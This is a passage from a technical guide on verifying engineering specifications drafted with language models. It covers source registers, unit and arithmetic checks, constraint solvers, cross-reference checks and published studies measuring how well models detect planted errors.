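| Size of each passage (baseline 1,200 tokens) | 300: much on the reactor building, little on other structures | 2,400: repeated the reactor building section almost word for word |
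| Overlap between passages (180 tokens) | 0: did not reliably reach the later structures | 360: repeated its own opening |
| Neighbouring passages added (1) | 0: more generic descriptions | 2: smoother text, but with placeholders for missing dimensions |
| Passages per document (4) | 1: few concrete parameters | 8: more detail on subsystems, but also "[Facility Name]" |

Passages of 600 tokens produced the densest technical detail, while the baseline covered the structures more evenly. The team judged the texts by reading them, and some of these differences may be due to chance. Copying the baseline settings to another project would be unwise. A checker should record the settings with each draft and expect omissions to change when the settings change.

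A badly placed cut can also turn a correct value into a wrong one. If a table gives 12 bar and its footnote gives 9 bar above 50 °C, a cut between them can leave the model with only the 12 bar figure. Mandelli and colleagues keep each table together with its headings and caption, and their software reconnects tables to section titles on an earlier page. But their system ran out of room on the reactor control section because the evidence nearly filled the model's input limit. They solved this by retrieving 4 passages instead of 16, so any value found only in the other 12 passages could no longer reach the draft.

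Scanned documents add errors before retrieval begins. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications*, Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues (2025) tested language models on licence documents for US nuclear plants. Text recognition misread "CRDM" (control rod drive mechanism) as "CROM". A small vision model, given a graph of safe operating conditions, reported a single pressure as the limit, although the limit was a curve. Newer models read graphs better, but values read off a curve are still worth flagging in the register, because the checker has to read the curve again.

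Retrieval can also fail to correct a value borrowed from another plant. The team gave a GPT-4o-based tool sections from other plants as examples and asked it to write one for the Farley plant. The tool gave the temperature of the coolant entering the reactor as 554.2 °F. With ten retrieved pages of Farley's own documents, it gave 553.8 °F. The correct figure was 541.1 °F.

### When the trail leads to the wrong place

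A register can look complete even if some of its citations don't support the values they accompany. In another of the tests by Mapes and colleagues, a model correctly gave the design pressure of Farley's containment building as 54 psi but cited table 6.2-6, which does not contain that figure. The model had taken the reference from a sentence in the plant's safety report. Mapes and colleagues blame the report, though the sentence may have cited the table only for the calculated accident pressure. Either way, someone has to open the table to find the mistake.

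*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) suggests testing such references by giving the model only the cited passage, asking the original question again, and checking whether the answer stays the same. When models named the sentences behind their own answers, roughly half of the selections failed this test. For a register, the question would omit the draft's value, as in "What is the test pressure of the small vessel?"

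A citation can give the right page but the wrong edition. The Farley draft named the 1974 edition of a mechanical engineering code, but the correct edition for that plant was the 1968 one with addenda to winter 1969. Choosing the newest edition would not have prevented this error, because a plant may remain bound by the code under which it was built. The register should therefore record which edition applies and who made that decision, and the checker should confirm this once for each source before checking the rows.

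Tracing a value to its source won't catch an error in the source. The fuel factor of 1.77 on Flight 143 came from the fueller, so a register that listed the fueller as the source would have shown a match. It helps to trace a value past any summaries to the calculation, test or drawing that produced it, and to compare it with a figure that someone obtained separately. If an error in the value could kill someone, an engineer should also judge whether the value is plausible for the equipment.

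Checking rows will not reveal a requirement that the draft omits, because an omitted requirement has no row. To find omissions, the checker builds a second register that lists every requirement in the sources and the document template. For each one, the checker records either the clause in the draft that covers it or the reason it does not apply. If the sources require a retest after any fire and the draft never mentions one, that row will have an empty cell. The second register will still miss any hazard that the sources overlook, which only someone who analyses the equipment itself can find.

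### Comparing registers after each edit

A later edit can damage a value that has already been checked, as the DELEGATE-52 tests showed. After each edit, the checker extracts the register again, and a program compares it with the previous one row by row.

Suppose an engineer asks a model to insert a clause on paint before clause 7.3 and to shorten the time between inspections to six months. The comparison might look like this:

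| Item | Before | After | Explanation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time between inspections | 12 months | 6 months | The engineer asked for it | Accept if a source supports 6 months |
| Test clause for the relief valve | 7.3 | 7.4 | The new clause moved the test | Accept after reading 7.4 |
| Relief valve opening pressure | 9 bar above 50 °C | 9 bar | None | Reject |
| Retest after any fire | Required | No row | None | Reject |

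Nobody accepts the edit until every changed, new or missing row has an explanation. Unchanged rows keep their verified status, so the checker doesn't have to trace all 5,000 items again.

An ordinary comparison of the two texts marks every rewritten sentence, so the lost temperature condition could easily go unnoticed among hundreds of harmless changes. The register reduces the list to changes in checkable items, but it can miss other changes, such as "close the inlet" becoming "close the outlet". Someone therefore still has to read the text comparison for the clauses the model edited.

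Comparing extractions from different drafts works only if the extraction is stable. If a language model does part of it, two runs on the same document may split a condition differently and produce differences that no edit caused. Running the extraction twice on an unchanged draft shows how often this happens. Giving each row a permanent identifier also helps, because clause numbers shift when someone inserts a paragraph.

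When a new edition of the valve calculation arrives, every row that cites the old one becomes unverified again, even if the draft hasn't changed. If a hash of each source is stored, as in Mandelli and colleagues' passage records, a program can detect the change and list the affected rows.

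## Checking units, arithmetic and cross-references by program

A program can find some errors without any source document by checking a draft against itself or the laws of physics. It follows fixed rules, so it gives the same answer every time, and rerunning it after each edit takes very little time or computing power. In *Smart development for smart standards*, Breiner, Collard and colleagues (2025) describe the error checks in programming tools as "cheap, fast, local and deterministic" and want similar tools for people who write standards. Most of the checks below start from the register.

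| Check | Input | Procedure | Output | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | A formula and the unit of each quantity | Compare the dimensions of the two sides | Formulas that are physically impossible | A wrong unit of the same kind, such as bar for MPa |
| Arithmetic | A stated result, its formula and its inputs | Recalculate | Results that differ by more than rounding | A wrong input that the author also used in the calculation |
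| Limits | Clauses rewritten as inequalities | Search for values that satisfy or break them | Clauses that conflict | A wrong limit that conflicts with nothing |
| Cross-references | Clause numbers, headings, cited editions | Follow each reference to its target | Missing or unlikely targets | A wrong clause on a similar subject |
| Table against text | All register rows for one quantity | Compare the values | Quantities with two values | The same wrong value in both places |
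| Plausible range | A value and an engineer's bounds for it | Test whether the value lies between them | Values outside the bounds | A wrong value inside them |

### Units and dimensions

Every mechanical quantity has a dimension, which a program can store as three exponents, for mass, length and time. Force is mass times acceleration, so its exponents are 1, 1 and −2. Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents, and dividing one by another subtracts the divisor's exponents.

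| Quantity | Unit | Mass | Length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | mm | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Force | N | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Torque | N·m | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Energy | J | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Pressure or stress | bar, MPa | 1 | −1 | −2 |

Suppose a draft calculates a tightening torque by multiplying a force of 300 N by a lever of 0.15 m and gives the result as 45 N. The force and the lever each have a length exponent of 1, so their product has an exponent of 2. The newton has an exponent of 1, so the program raises an alert. The unit should be N·m. The check relies on the principle that the meaning of a formula should not depend on the choice of units, which Josopait calls dimensional invariance in *Checking C++ Programs for Dimensional Consistency*.

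The same check passes "2 bar" where the source has "2 MPa", even though 2 MPa is 20 bar, because both are units of pressure. It also passes foot-pounds in place of newton-metres. Torque and energy have the same dimensional exponents, so a program can tell them apart only if someone labels each value with the kind of quantity it is. Gauge pressure, which is measured relative to the surrounding air, and absolute pressure, which is about 1 bar higher, have the same unit and can also be told apart only by a label.

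A program that carries units through a calculation would have stopped the fuel error on Flight 143. If someone had entered 1.77 as a specific gravity, which has no unit, multiplying it by 7,682 litres would have given a result in litres, but the flight plan needed kilograms. If they had entered 1.77 as pounds per litre, the program would have converted the result to about 6,170 kg.

Somebody has to tell the program what each symbol means, because P could stand for pressure, power or a load. *SA4U* (2022) describes how two earlier tools for computer code dealt with this. Osprey needed people to annotate the code by hand, while Phys guesses units from variable names. *Incremental units-of-measure verification* (2024) tried unit checking on parts of a weather model with over half a million lines of code, and concluded that only part of the process can be automatic, because it requires knowledge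 of the subject and of what the programmer intended. Documentation should supply some of that knowledge, but for most scientific programs it is often incomplete or missing. That paper's tool still found an undocumented unit conversion, though it was not a bug.

Extracting units from prose causes further losses. *Toten* (2026) describes a system for technical text in Brazilian Portuguese, tested on 70 questions about whether dimensions match. It answered 63 and got 61 right, which is 97% of its answers but 87% of all the questions. Pint, the library it uses to compare units, scored 98.5% when given unit strings already separated from the text, so the comparison works well. A checker should count unanswered items as unchecked.

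The program's table of units also needs checking. *Using MathML to Represent Units of Measurement for Improved Ontology Alignment* (2013) reports a definition of the joule that lacked the metre squared. A checker using that definition would wrongly flag every correct energy formula.

### Recalculating derived values

Many numbers in a specification follow from other numbers in it. The wall thickness of a cylindrical pressure vessel is a simple case. For each millimetre of the vessel's length, a pressure P inside a diameter D pushes the two halves apart with a force of P × D. The wall holds them together on both sides, and if it is t thick and may carry a stress S, it can resist 2 × S × t. Setting the two equal gives

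t = PD / (2S).

With P = 2 MPa, D = 1,000 mm and S = 138 MPa, the thickness is 2 × 1,000 ÷ 276 = 7.2 mm. If a model misreads the pressure as 2 bar (0.2 MPa), the formula gives 0.72 mm. Whether recalculation exposes the mistake depends on when the model made it.

| Draft | Stated pressure | Stated thickness | Recalculated thickness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 MPa | 7.2 mm | 7.2 mm | Pass |
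| Wrong unit, thickness copied from the source | 2 bar | 7.2 mm | 0.72 mm | Alert |
| Wrong unit, thickness calculated from it | 2 bar | 0.72 mm | 0.72 mm | Pass |

In the middle row, a discrepancy of a factor of exactly ten strongly suggests that someone confused MPa with bar. The last row is the dangerous one because the draft's arithmetic is correct, yet a wall 0.72 mm thick would carry about ten times the permitted stress at the real pressure of 2 MPa. The calculator check on Flight 143 had the same weakness, since it covered the multiplication but not the conversion factor.

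The program should accept only values rounded up for a minimum and only values rounded down for a maximum. The unrounded thickness is 7.246 mm, so a draft that gives 7.2 mm as the minimum permits a wall slightly too thin, but an ordinary rounding tolerance would accept it. A minimum of 7.3 mm would be acceptable. The program should also use the formula that the standard prescribes, because vessel codes add terms for factors such as welds and corrosion.

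Statcheck, the best-known recalculation tool, checks statistics in research papers. It looks for results in a fixed notation that gives a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (roughly, how much data the test had) and a p-value (the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect). *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) explains that the tool recomputes the p-value from the other two numbers and reports any disagreement.

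The accuracy of statcheck is disputed. Schmidt (2016, with a 2017 postscript) reanalysed the developers' own published data on 1,120 tests in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*. By Schmidt's count, statcheck raised 48 alerts, 29 for real inconsistencies and 19 false alarms, and missed an estimated 27 inconsistencies. That is a precision of 60% and a detection rate of 52%, which is poor for a program that only repeats a calculation.

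Statcheck probably missed errors mainly because it failed to read the tests containing them. It did not recognize 435 of the 1,120 tests. If about 5% of those were inconsistent, as Schmidt estimates for the whole set, they would contain some 22 errors, most of the number missed. *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (2024) points out that results in tables are rarely in a notation the tool can read. Some false alarms occur because researchers who run many tests may correct their p-values for this, and statcheck doesn't recognize the correction.

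A specification also gives values in tables, and its formulas have exceptions, so a program may be unable to read some derived values or match them to a formula. The recalculation report should list all of these values, as well as every value that differs from the recalculated result.

### Turning limits into inequalities

A constraint solver is a program that searches for values that make a set of statements true at the same time. If no such values exist, the statements contradict each other. Suppose that the pressure vessel standard contains these clauses, where p is the operating pressure and r the pressure at which the relief valve opens:

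| Clause | Text | Inequality at 80 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | At 80 °C, the vessel shall operate at 10 bar | p = 10 |
| 5.2 | Above 50 °C, the relief valve shall open at 9 bar ± 0.3 bar | 8.7 ≤ r ≤ 9.3 |
| 5.3 | The relief valve shall stay closed in normal operation | p < r |

Together, clauses 4.1 and 5.3 require r to be above 10, while clause 5.2 allows at most 9.3. The solver reports that there is no solution and lists the three clauses, but it can't determine which one is wrong. If the draft omitted clause 5.3, perhaps because every engineer takes it for granted, the solver would find no conflict. Someone therefore has to add such unwritten rules.

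To find the conflict, the checker has to ask the solver for a permitted operating pressure p and a permitted valve setting r for which p ≥ r. If clause 4.1 allows any pressure from 6 to 10 bar, the solver then returns an example such as a vessel at 9 bar with a valve that opens at 8.8. If the checker asks only whether the clauses can be satisfied together, the solver can pick 7 bar, where the valve stays closed, and report that they agree.

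Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, measured how many errors such checks find. They used 64 published safety requirements for a dialysis machine. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, translated the requirements into formulas, and the solver Z3 tested them. Hall and Eiers then wrote a faulty version of each requirement, for example with a changed threshold or a wrong action, and inserted these into the set one at a time.

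None of the 64 faults caused a contradiction, including one that reversed the requirement for disconnection and an alarm when the dialysis fluid falls below 33 °C. The solver reports a contradiction only when no situation satisfies every rule, and a rule about fluid below 33 °C is automatically satisfied when the fluid is warmer.

Hall and Eiers compared the formula for each faulty version with the formula for the original, and the solver found a difference in 63 of the 64 cases. This comparison needs a correct original, so it can't verify a first draft, but it is well suited to checking edits. If a model changes "at most 2 bar a minute" to "less than 2 bar a minute", the solver returns 2, the only value on which the two versions differ.

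The solver also checks for requirements that can never apply. In the dialysis set, one requirement puts the machine into bypass mode when the fluid's conductivity goes outside its permissible limits. Another requires the conductivity to be between 12.5 and 16.0 millisiemens per centimetre. If the solver treats the second requirement as always true, bypass mode never happens and the first looks redundant. An engineer would keep both, because bypass mode protects the patient if the fluid goes out of range anyway. Hall and Eiers sensibly treat such alerts as reasons to check the requirements, not as proof of an error.

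Inequalities also help with tolerance stacking, in which small permitted deviations add up. Suppose three plates, each 20 mm ± 0.1 mm thick, have to fit into a slot 60.2 mm wide. In the worst case, all three are 20.1 mm thick, so each passes inspection but together they measure 60.3 mm and don't fit. A solver can find such a case by searching for permitted thicknesses that add up to more than 60.2 mm. Engineers sometimes combine tolerances as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives ± 0.17 mm here and a fit in nearly all cases. That assumes the deviations are independent and centred on 20 mm, which may not hold for a batch of plates from one badly set machine.

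### Who writes the formulas

An engineer can write the inequalities, or a language model can write them for an engineer to review. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) applies the second approach to laws, having a model and experts work together on rules that a program can execute. Breiner and colleagues wrote in 2025 that language models were still unreliable at encoding expert knowledge. Sonnet 4.6 has since translated all 64 dialysis requirements into valid solver input at the first attempt, but a valid formula can still have the wrong meaning.

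A solver can miss conflicts when one quantity has several names. Breiner and colleagues expect three engineers to call the same maximum temperature T_max, Tmax and max_temp, which a solver would treat as three unrelated quantities. Hall and Eiers avoided this by giving the model a fixed list of 85 variables.

The text itself may have more than one reading. The dialysis requirements set different air-detection thresholds for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", so two thresholds could apply at 200 mL/min. Hall and Eiers had the model translate each requirement five times and used the solver to compare the results. The translations disagreed for 12 of the 64 requirements, and the model rewrote those requirements until all five translations matched. This is a good way to find unclear clauses, but the agreed reading can still be wrong, and a committee has to decide which threshold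 it meant to apply at 200 mL/min.

A common test of a translation from prose to formula is to turn the formula back into prose, translate that prose into a new formula, and compare the two formulas. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) applies a version of this test to Texas statutes and explains why it can fail. For example, a model translating the clause "Above 50 °C, the relief valve shall open at 9 bar" might drop the temperature. The prose made from that formula would then also lack the temperature, as would the new formula, so the two formulas would match and the test would miss the error.

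In a second set of 144 requirements, for a pump that delivers painkillers, 135 passed the round trip at first. The other nine had faults such as lost "otherwise" branches or lost constraints from tables, and one repair fixed them all. Requirements about time are also difficult. Hall and Eiers could only approximate "the blood pump stops and remains stopped", because their formulas describe a single moment. They advise against using their results in safety-critical work without independent expert review.

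Someone who knows the equipment therefore has to compare each formula with its clause. Doing this for a whole specification is a lot of work, so it makes sense to start with the limits that protect people. Breiner and colleagues similarly recommend formal versions only for content that is clear and stable.

### Following cross-references

A program can treat a document as a graph, in which each clause is a point and each reference is an arrow from one clause to another. *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (2020) builds such graphs for US and German statutes in three steps. The program finds text that matches a citation pattern, parses it into a law and a section, and then matches it to the place in the text it refers to. Given "test as in clause 7.3", a program would find the phrase, read it as clause 7.3 of the same document, and locate that clause.

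A reference is broken if its target doesn't exist, such as a reference to clause 7.9 in a chapter that ends at 7.5. *Measuring Law Over Time* (2021) keeps only references whose source and target are both known, and it doesn't recognize references that use a law's popular name. That is reasonable for research on how law grows, but a program that checks specifications needs to list every reference it could not resolve.

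The drafting tool of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, marks broken references with a question mark. Their *Online Standards Development* (2026) tells committees to look for these marks before submitting a draft.

It is harder to check that a cross-reference points to the intended clause. The program can compare the words around the reference with the target's heading, and flag "test as in clause 7.2" if clause 7.2 is headed "Paint". But it would accept a reference to clause 7.4, "Leak test of the relief valve", when the author meant the opening test in 7.3. It is safer for the author to link each reference to a permanent identifier when first writing it. *Smart Contract Templates* (2016) suggests making these links work in both directions, so that someone about to edit a clause can see which others depend on it.

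A reference to another document must also cite the right edition. The program can check that the cited year is on the project's approved list and, if it has the text of that edition, that the cited clause exists. It can't determine which edition belongs on the list, and automatically choosing the newest would have been wrong for the Farley plant.

The graph also reveals faults that can't be seen in a single clause. Breiner and colleagues found a circle of six definitions, each depending on the next, in a risk management standard from NIST, the US standards institute. A program can also compare the documents cited in the text with the list of normative references at the front, to find any that are missing from the list or never cited.

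This comparison is easy for a program, but language models often fail at it. The 14 models that Wang and colleagues tested on Chinese national standards found between 32% and 60% of the planted errors in normative references. An answer counted only if it gave the right section and the exact type of error. Wang and colleagues also built a reviewing system that combines language models with rule-based scanners for obligation words, terms, section numbers and references. Removing the scanners lowered the system's detection rate.

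### Repeated values and plausible ranges

A program can compare tables with text by grouping the register rows that have the same quantity, design and condition, then listing any group with more than one value. If the text requires inspection every 12 months and the table every 24, the program lists both rows together. The conditions must match because 12 bar up to 50 °C and 9 bar above 50 °C can both be correct. The comparison fails if the same quantity is named "time between inspections" in the text's row and "service interval" in the table's row, so the register should use one fixed name for each quantity.

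A range check compares a value with bounds that an engineer chose, preferably before seeing the draft. Jet fuel weighs roughly 0.75 to 0.85 kg a litre, so bounds of 0.7 and 0.9 would have rejected the factor of 1.77 used on Flight 143. A lower bound of 3 mm for the wall of a steel vessel a metre across would catch the thickness of 0.72 mm that passed recalculation. In the Idaho draft, using the facility's own limit of 20 megawatts as an upper bound would have caught the reactor power of 600 megawatts.

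Range checks are best at finding values that are wrong by a factor of ten or more. The wrong leak limit in the Idaho draft was less than twice the correct one, so reasonable bounds could easily include both. Tighter bounds catch more errors but also flag more correct values, especially in unusual designs.

### Machine-readable standards

Much of the difficulty in these checks is in extracting values and conditions from prose. Standards bodies are trying to remove this difficulty by changing how standards are written. In the SMART programme (Standards that are Machine Applicable, Readable and Transferable), authors mark each provision as a requirement, recommendation or permission while they write. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) developed a scale for such documents that runs from level 0, paper, to level 4, content whose meaning software can interpret. CEN and CENELEC's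 *SMART Standards* gives the European goal as level 3, at which software can pick out individual requirements.

In January 2026 the SMART drafting tool was not yet available at ISO, and CEN and CENELEC offered it to at most 20 committees. By March, committees could take a SMART standard to a formal vote and publication, according to CEN and CENELEC's *Transforming European Standards with the SMART Project* (2026). The European project still excludes amendments, corrections and harmonized standards. Harmonized standards, which companies use to show that they comply with EU law, include many European safety standards.

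IEC and ISO formed a joint unit for this work in 2025. Maria Lazarte, a product manager at the unit, said in an interview with the German standards organization DKE that the programme was "moving from exploration to implementation" (DKE, *SMART Solutions for Standards*, 2026). So far the unit has mostly converted existing standards, and adding the features during drafting was still in progress in May 2026. DKE is also building a German service that classifies the provisions of a standard and delivers them in ReqIF, a file format that engineering software can import, so that companies will not have to copy requirements out of PDF files by hand (Schmitz-Kuhl, *SMART Standards*, 2026).

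These labels would give a checker a large part of the register but not the inequalities, because, as Breiner and colleagues note, machine-readable standards typically encode a document's structure and not its technical content. *Machine-interpretable Engineering Design Standards for Valve Specification* (2025) goes further by rewriting parts of American valve standards as formal statements. From these, a reasoning program concluded that a particular ball valve on the market met a given specification.

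Mistakes also matter more in machine-readable standards. Engineers who read a standard today use their own judgment to resolve small inconsistencies, but Breiner and colleagues warn that this protection disappears when software applies the standard directly. A design program could apply a wrong limit without anyone noticing.

### A wrong value used consistently

A wrong value passes every check described here if the document uses it consistently. Suppose the relief valve should open at 12 bar at normal temperatures, but the model wrote 14 bar everywhere, including in the table and as the vessel's maximum pressure. The unit check passes because bar is a unit of pressure. Recalculating the wall thickness gives the same result because the model calculated it from 14 bar. The solver finds no conflict because the vessel operates at 10 bar, which is below 14. The references lead to the right clauses,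 the table agrees with the text, and 14 bar is an ordinary pressure for a small vessel. Someone would find the error only by checking the specification against the valve calculation, which gives 12 bar.

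## Using language models as checkers

A language model can compare the draft with the valve calculation and detect that one gives 14 bar and the other 12, even if they use different names for the valve. It can also detect that a temperature condition has been dropped or that "shall" has become "should", which fixed rules often miss. Unlike a program with fixed rules, it may give different answers when it checks the same text again. It also misses some errors and flags some correct text.

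### Setting up the review

A model given only the draft can find contradictions, impossible values and departures from what it learned in training. To find a wrong value that is plausible and consistent, it also needs the source. The register already pairs each value with its source, so a program can go through the rows and have the model check each clause against the source passage. This won't reveal a conflict between a clause and a table forty pages later, because the model is never given both at once. Finding such conflicts takes a separate request that includes the whole document, or at least all the clauses on one subject.

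*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in Chinese financial documents and compared several ways of dividing the work. The table gives averages for five small Qwen3 variants from 2025.

| Text in each request | Error types in each request | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | All | 28.5% | 36.9% |
| Whole document | One | 36.7% | 15.8% |
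| One part | All | 38.0% | 14.6% |
| One part | One | 29.4% | 32.2% |

Asking about one error type at a time, or splitting the document into parts, found more errors but more than halved the precision. Doing both gave almost the same result as doing neither, for no obvious reason. He and colleagues recommend checking the whole document for all error types at once, which had the best balance of detection and precision. Many of their planted errors were contradictions between distant paragraphs, which a model can't detect when given only one part. In a safety specification, a missed error usually does more harm than a false alarm, so it makes sense to run the check in more than one way and merge the alerts.

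The wording of the request also affects how well a model finds errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors in scientific papers and gave models three versions of the instructions. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% of the errors in astrophysics papers. With 471 words of instructions that named four kinds of error, it found 52.5%. Nearly 6,000 words of detailed instructions raised this only to 53.3%, but they reduced the share of clearly false alerts on papers without planted errors from 19.3% with the 471-word version to 5.2%.

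He and colleagues also told the models to copy the faulty sentence exactly. A program can then search the document for the quotation and discard the alert if the quotation isn't there. This precaution is sensible because models sometimes describe material they haven't seen. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) gave two models papers without the figures, and half of the reviews described figures that the models had never received.

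Running the same check several times finds some extra errors, but a model tends to fail in the same places. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested models on medical physics calculations and ran the five cheapest twice. Of the items a model failed in one run, it also failed 51% to 90% in the other, depending on the model.

### A checker for operator manuals

The most detailed of these tests on engineering documents, *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026), uses translated operator manuals for farm machinery, which the manufacturer publishes in 16 to 26 languages. Checking a translation against the English version is similar to checking a draft against its source, because the numbers, obligations and conditions should all be the same.

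Oksanen trained the checker on ten manuals from one manufacturer and tested it on two others from the same manufacturer. The checker was EuroLLM-1.7B-Instruct, which is very small by current standards. It learned from 17,295 examples to answer either "Same meaning." or "Check:" followed by the difference. For the test, a program changed numbers and units in the two manuals, and a language model added wording errors, with one error in each altered passage. This produced 5,332 planted errors in 24 languages.

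Before training, the model detected 19% of the planted errors and raised alerts on 19% of the unmodified passages, so its alerts were almost useless for finding errors. After training, it detected 91% of the errors and raised alerts on 3.4% of the unmodified passages. The table also shows results for back-translation, a different method described below.

| Planted error | Example | Number | Trained checker | Back-translation, untrained | Back-translation, trained |
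|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 30 hours becomes 300 | 1,094 | 85% | 97% | 93% |
| Unit | 85 Nm becomes 85 N | 383 | 62% | 100% | 88% |
| Opposite word | "Switch off" becomes "switch on" | 1,098 | 93% | 70% | 60% |
| Weakened obligation | "Must" becomes "should" | 756 | 96% | 94% | 30% |
| Lost negation | "Must not" becomes "may" | 988 | 98% | 85% | 66% |
| Lost condition | "After cleaning" disappears | 1,013 | 97% | 54% | 56% |

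The checker was best at catching wording errors, which are the hardest for a program to catch, and weaker at numbers and units. In its training examples, wrong numbers had been doubled, halved or multiplied by 1.5, while in the test they had a single digit changed or the decimal point moved. It caught at least 93% of the changed digits and at least 86% of the numbers that were ten times too large. But it caught only 4% to 55% of the numbers that were ten times too small, depending on the training run, and it never caught "Nm" changed to "N". An organization that tests its own checker should therefore plant every kind of error it worries about, including kinds that were not in the training examples.

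Most alerts on real text were false. Oksanen ran the checker on 500 unmodified Finnish passages and examined all 20 alerts. Only one identified a real difference, a missing "whenever possible". In ten cases the checker treated "tulee", a normal Finnish way of expressing an obligation, as "should". In the other nine it reported a missing negation where the translator had expressed the same prohibition in a positive or restrictive form. Oksanen also examined 20 passages without alerts and found that two differed from the English. One contained an added word, and the other had been paired with the wrong English passage.

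A simple rule check, which compares the numbers and units in the two versions, caught every planted number and unit error. It flagged only 0.8% of the unmodified passages, but also 38% of 432 harmless edits, such as writing "N·m" for "Nm". It wrongly flagged every edit involving a thousands separator or an alternative unit spelling. These edits caused 158 of its roughly 163 false alarms, so a better list of equivalent spellings would remove nearly all of them. Combining the rule check with the trained model raised detection to 97% of the errors other than lost conditions. This suggests using a program to check a specification's numbers and units where possible, and a language model mainly to check the words around them.

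### When the model repairs the error

Oksanen also tested back-translation. A model translates the foreign text back into English, and an English-speaking expert compares the result with the original. In the study, a program with fixed rules stood in for the expert. The untrained model's English still showed 81% of the planted errors. Training the model on the manufacturer's manuals improved its scores for translation quality but reduced the share of visible errors to 65%.

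Detection worsened most for weakened obligations. In one case, the English manual said that used oil "must be collected", and the altered Estonian version said "should". The trained model translated the Estonian back as "must", so the back-translation didn't show the error. The model had learned the manuals' usual wording and wrote that instead. Oksanen compared some of the back-translations by eye and saw the weakened obligation in all nine from the untrained model but in none of the nine from the trained one. The rules were unreliable for lost conditions, so the low figures for those in the table are weak evidence.

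The same could happen whenever a checking model rewrites a clause before anyone compares it with the source. If the draft says "The operator should close the inlet" and the source says "must", a model might summarize the draft's clause with "must" because standards usually use that word. The summary would then match the source, but the draft would still be wrong. Having the model compare the original wording of the draft and the source is safer.

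### Errors in longer documents

He et al. planted 4,123 errors in 973 financial documents, most of them a few thousand words long. The best model in the main test was GPT-4o, which they ran in May 2025. They counted an answer as correct only if it quoted the right sentence and named the right type of error.

| Planted error | GPT-4o detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 90% | 74% |
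| Contradictory dates | 80% | 39% |
| Missing number | 74% | 55% |
| Two values for one quantity | 60% | 9% |
| Conflicting clauses | 43% | 57% |
| Wrong legal reference | 27% | 60% |
| Wrong calculation | 22% | 6% |

Overall, GPT-4o found 67% of the errors with a precision of 38%. Two finance students who reviewed 100 of the documents missed more errors than GPT-4o did, but their precision was above 80%. On a small English set of 56 documents, the newer GPT-5 found 50% of the errors with a precision of 57%. The models did much worse on the longest documents, such as prospectuses, and six of nine scored lowest on errors in the middle of a document.

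Language models vary widely in how many errors they find in scientific papers. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 machine learning papers and tested two open models, Pixtral-Large from late 2024 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B from early 2025. The models found 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% when briefly instructed to cross-check the numbers and figures. Given only the text and no such instruction, Pixtral-Large found 36% of the numbers that contradicted another part of the paper, and Qwen2.5-VL found 1%. Neither model detected sentences that reversed a trend, for example from rising to falling accuracy. Adding the figures lowered detection.

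Zubeldia and colleagues used newer models, from the first half of 2026, and planted 357 errors in 30 papers. These are the detection rates with the long instructions, for astrophysics papers and then for machine learning papers:

| Planted error | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical, such as swapped digits | 79%, 84% | 80%, 91% | 58%, 58% |
| Mathematical, such as a reversed sign | 55%, 78% | 76%, 91% | 45%, 62% |
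| Misreported content of a cited paper | 21%, 58% | 18%, 58% | 11%, 27% |
| General, such as methods that contradict results | 58%, 69% | 73%, 84% | 36%, 58% |
| All | 53%, 72% | 61%, 81% | 37%, 51% |

The models were given only the paper, so they had to judge claims about other papers from memory. They seem to have learned the machine learning literature better, which would explain much of the difference in that row. Zubeldia and colleagues also built Skepthical, a system that has to retrieve and read the cited papers. It found 47% of the misreported citations in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. Claude Code, a coding agent with access to the same papers, never retrieved any. A plant's design documents are rarely public, so a model will have learned even less about them than about astrophysics, and the checking system has to supply the source every time. When Skepthical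 missed a citation error, it had usually not selected the claim for checking. A register prevents such omissions by giving every item a row.

A citation to the wrong page of the right document is harder to catch than a citation to the wrong document. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on legal citations. They caught nearly every citation to the wrong case, but only 37% to 61% of the hardest errors in court opinions, where the case was right and the page was wrong. The models often accepted a page because it dealt with the same topic. With instructions that focused on the cited page, they caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. A model checking a register may likewise accept a passage about the large vessel's test pressure as support for the small vessel's.

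### An older test on software designs

Some of the weaknesses in early tests came from the format of the documents. Fukuda, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025), in *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on pairs of software design documents from Fujitsu. They put two inconsistencies in each pair, such as a process called "execute" in one document and "execution" in the other. Most of the content was in spreadsheets. When given this content as comma-separated values, which don't distinguish headings from values, GPT-4o found 53% of the errors. After converting the content to a format with marked headings, it found 96%.

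Those documents had fewer than 500 Japanese characters. At 6,000 to 7,000 characters, GPT-4o's detection rate fell to 33%, partly because the model lost information during the conversion. In Fujitsu's trial with car software, nearly 70% of the design documents had more than 5,000 characters. Newer models can handle far longer texts, so the exact rates are out of date. But anyone setting up a check today should still make sure that table headings reach the model intact, and test the check on documents of realistic length.

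### The models of late 2026

No one appears to have published a test of the late-2026 models on a complete engineering specification. The closest test, by Nusrat, covers calculations such as the thickness of a shielding wall or how long a radiotherapy machine should run to deliver a prescribed dose. The model received the inputs and a colleague's work, either as a worksheet showing every step or as only the final result. Half of the calculations were correct, and each of the others contained one planted error.

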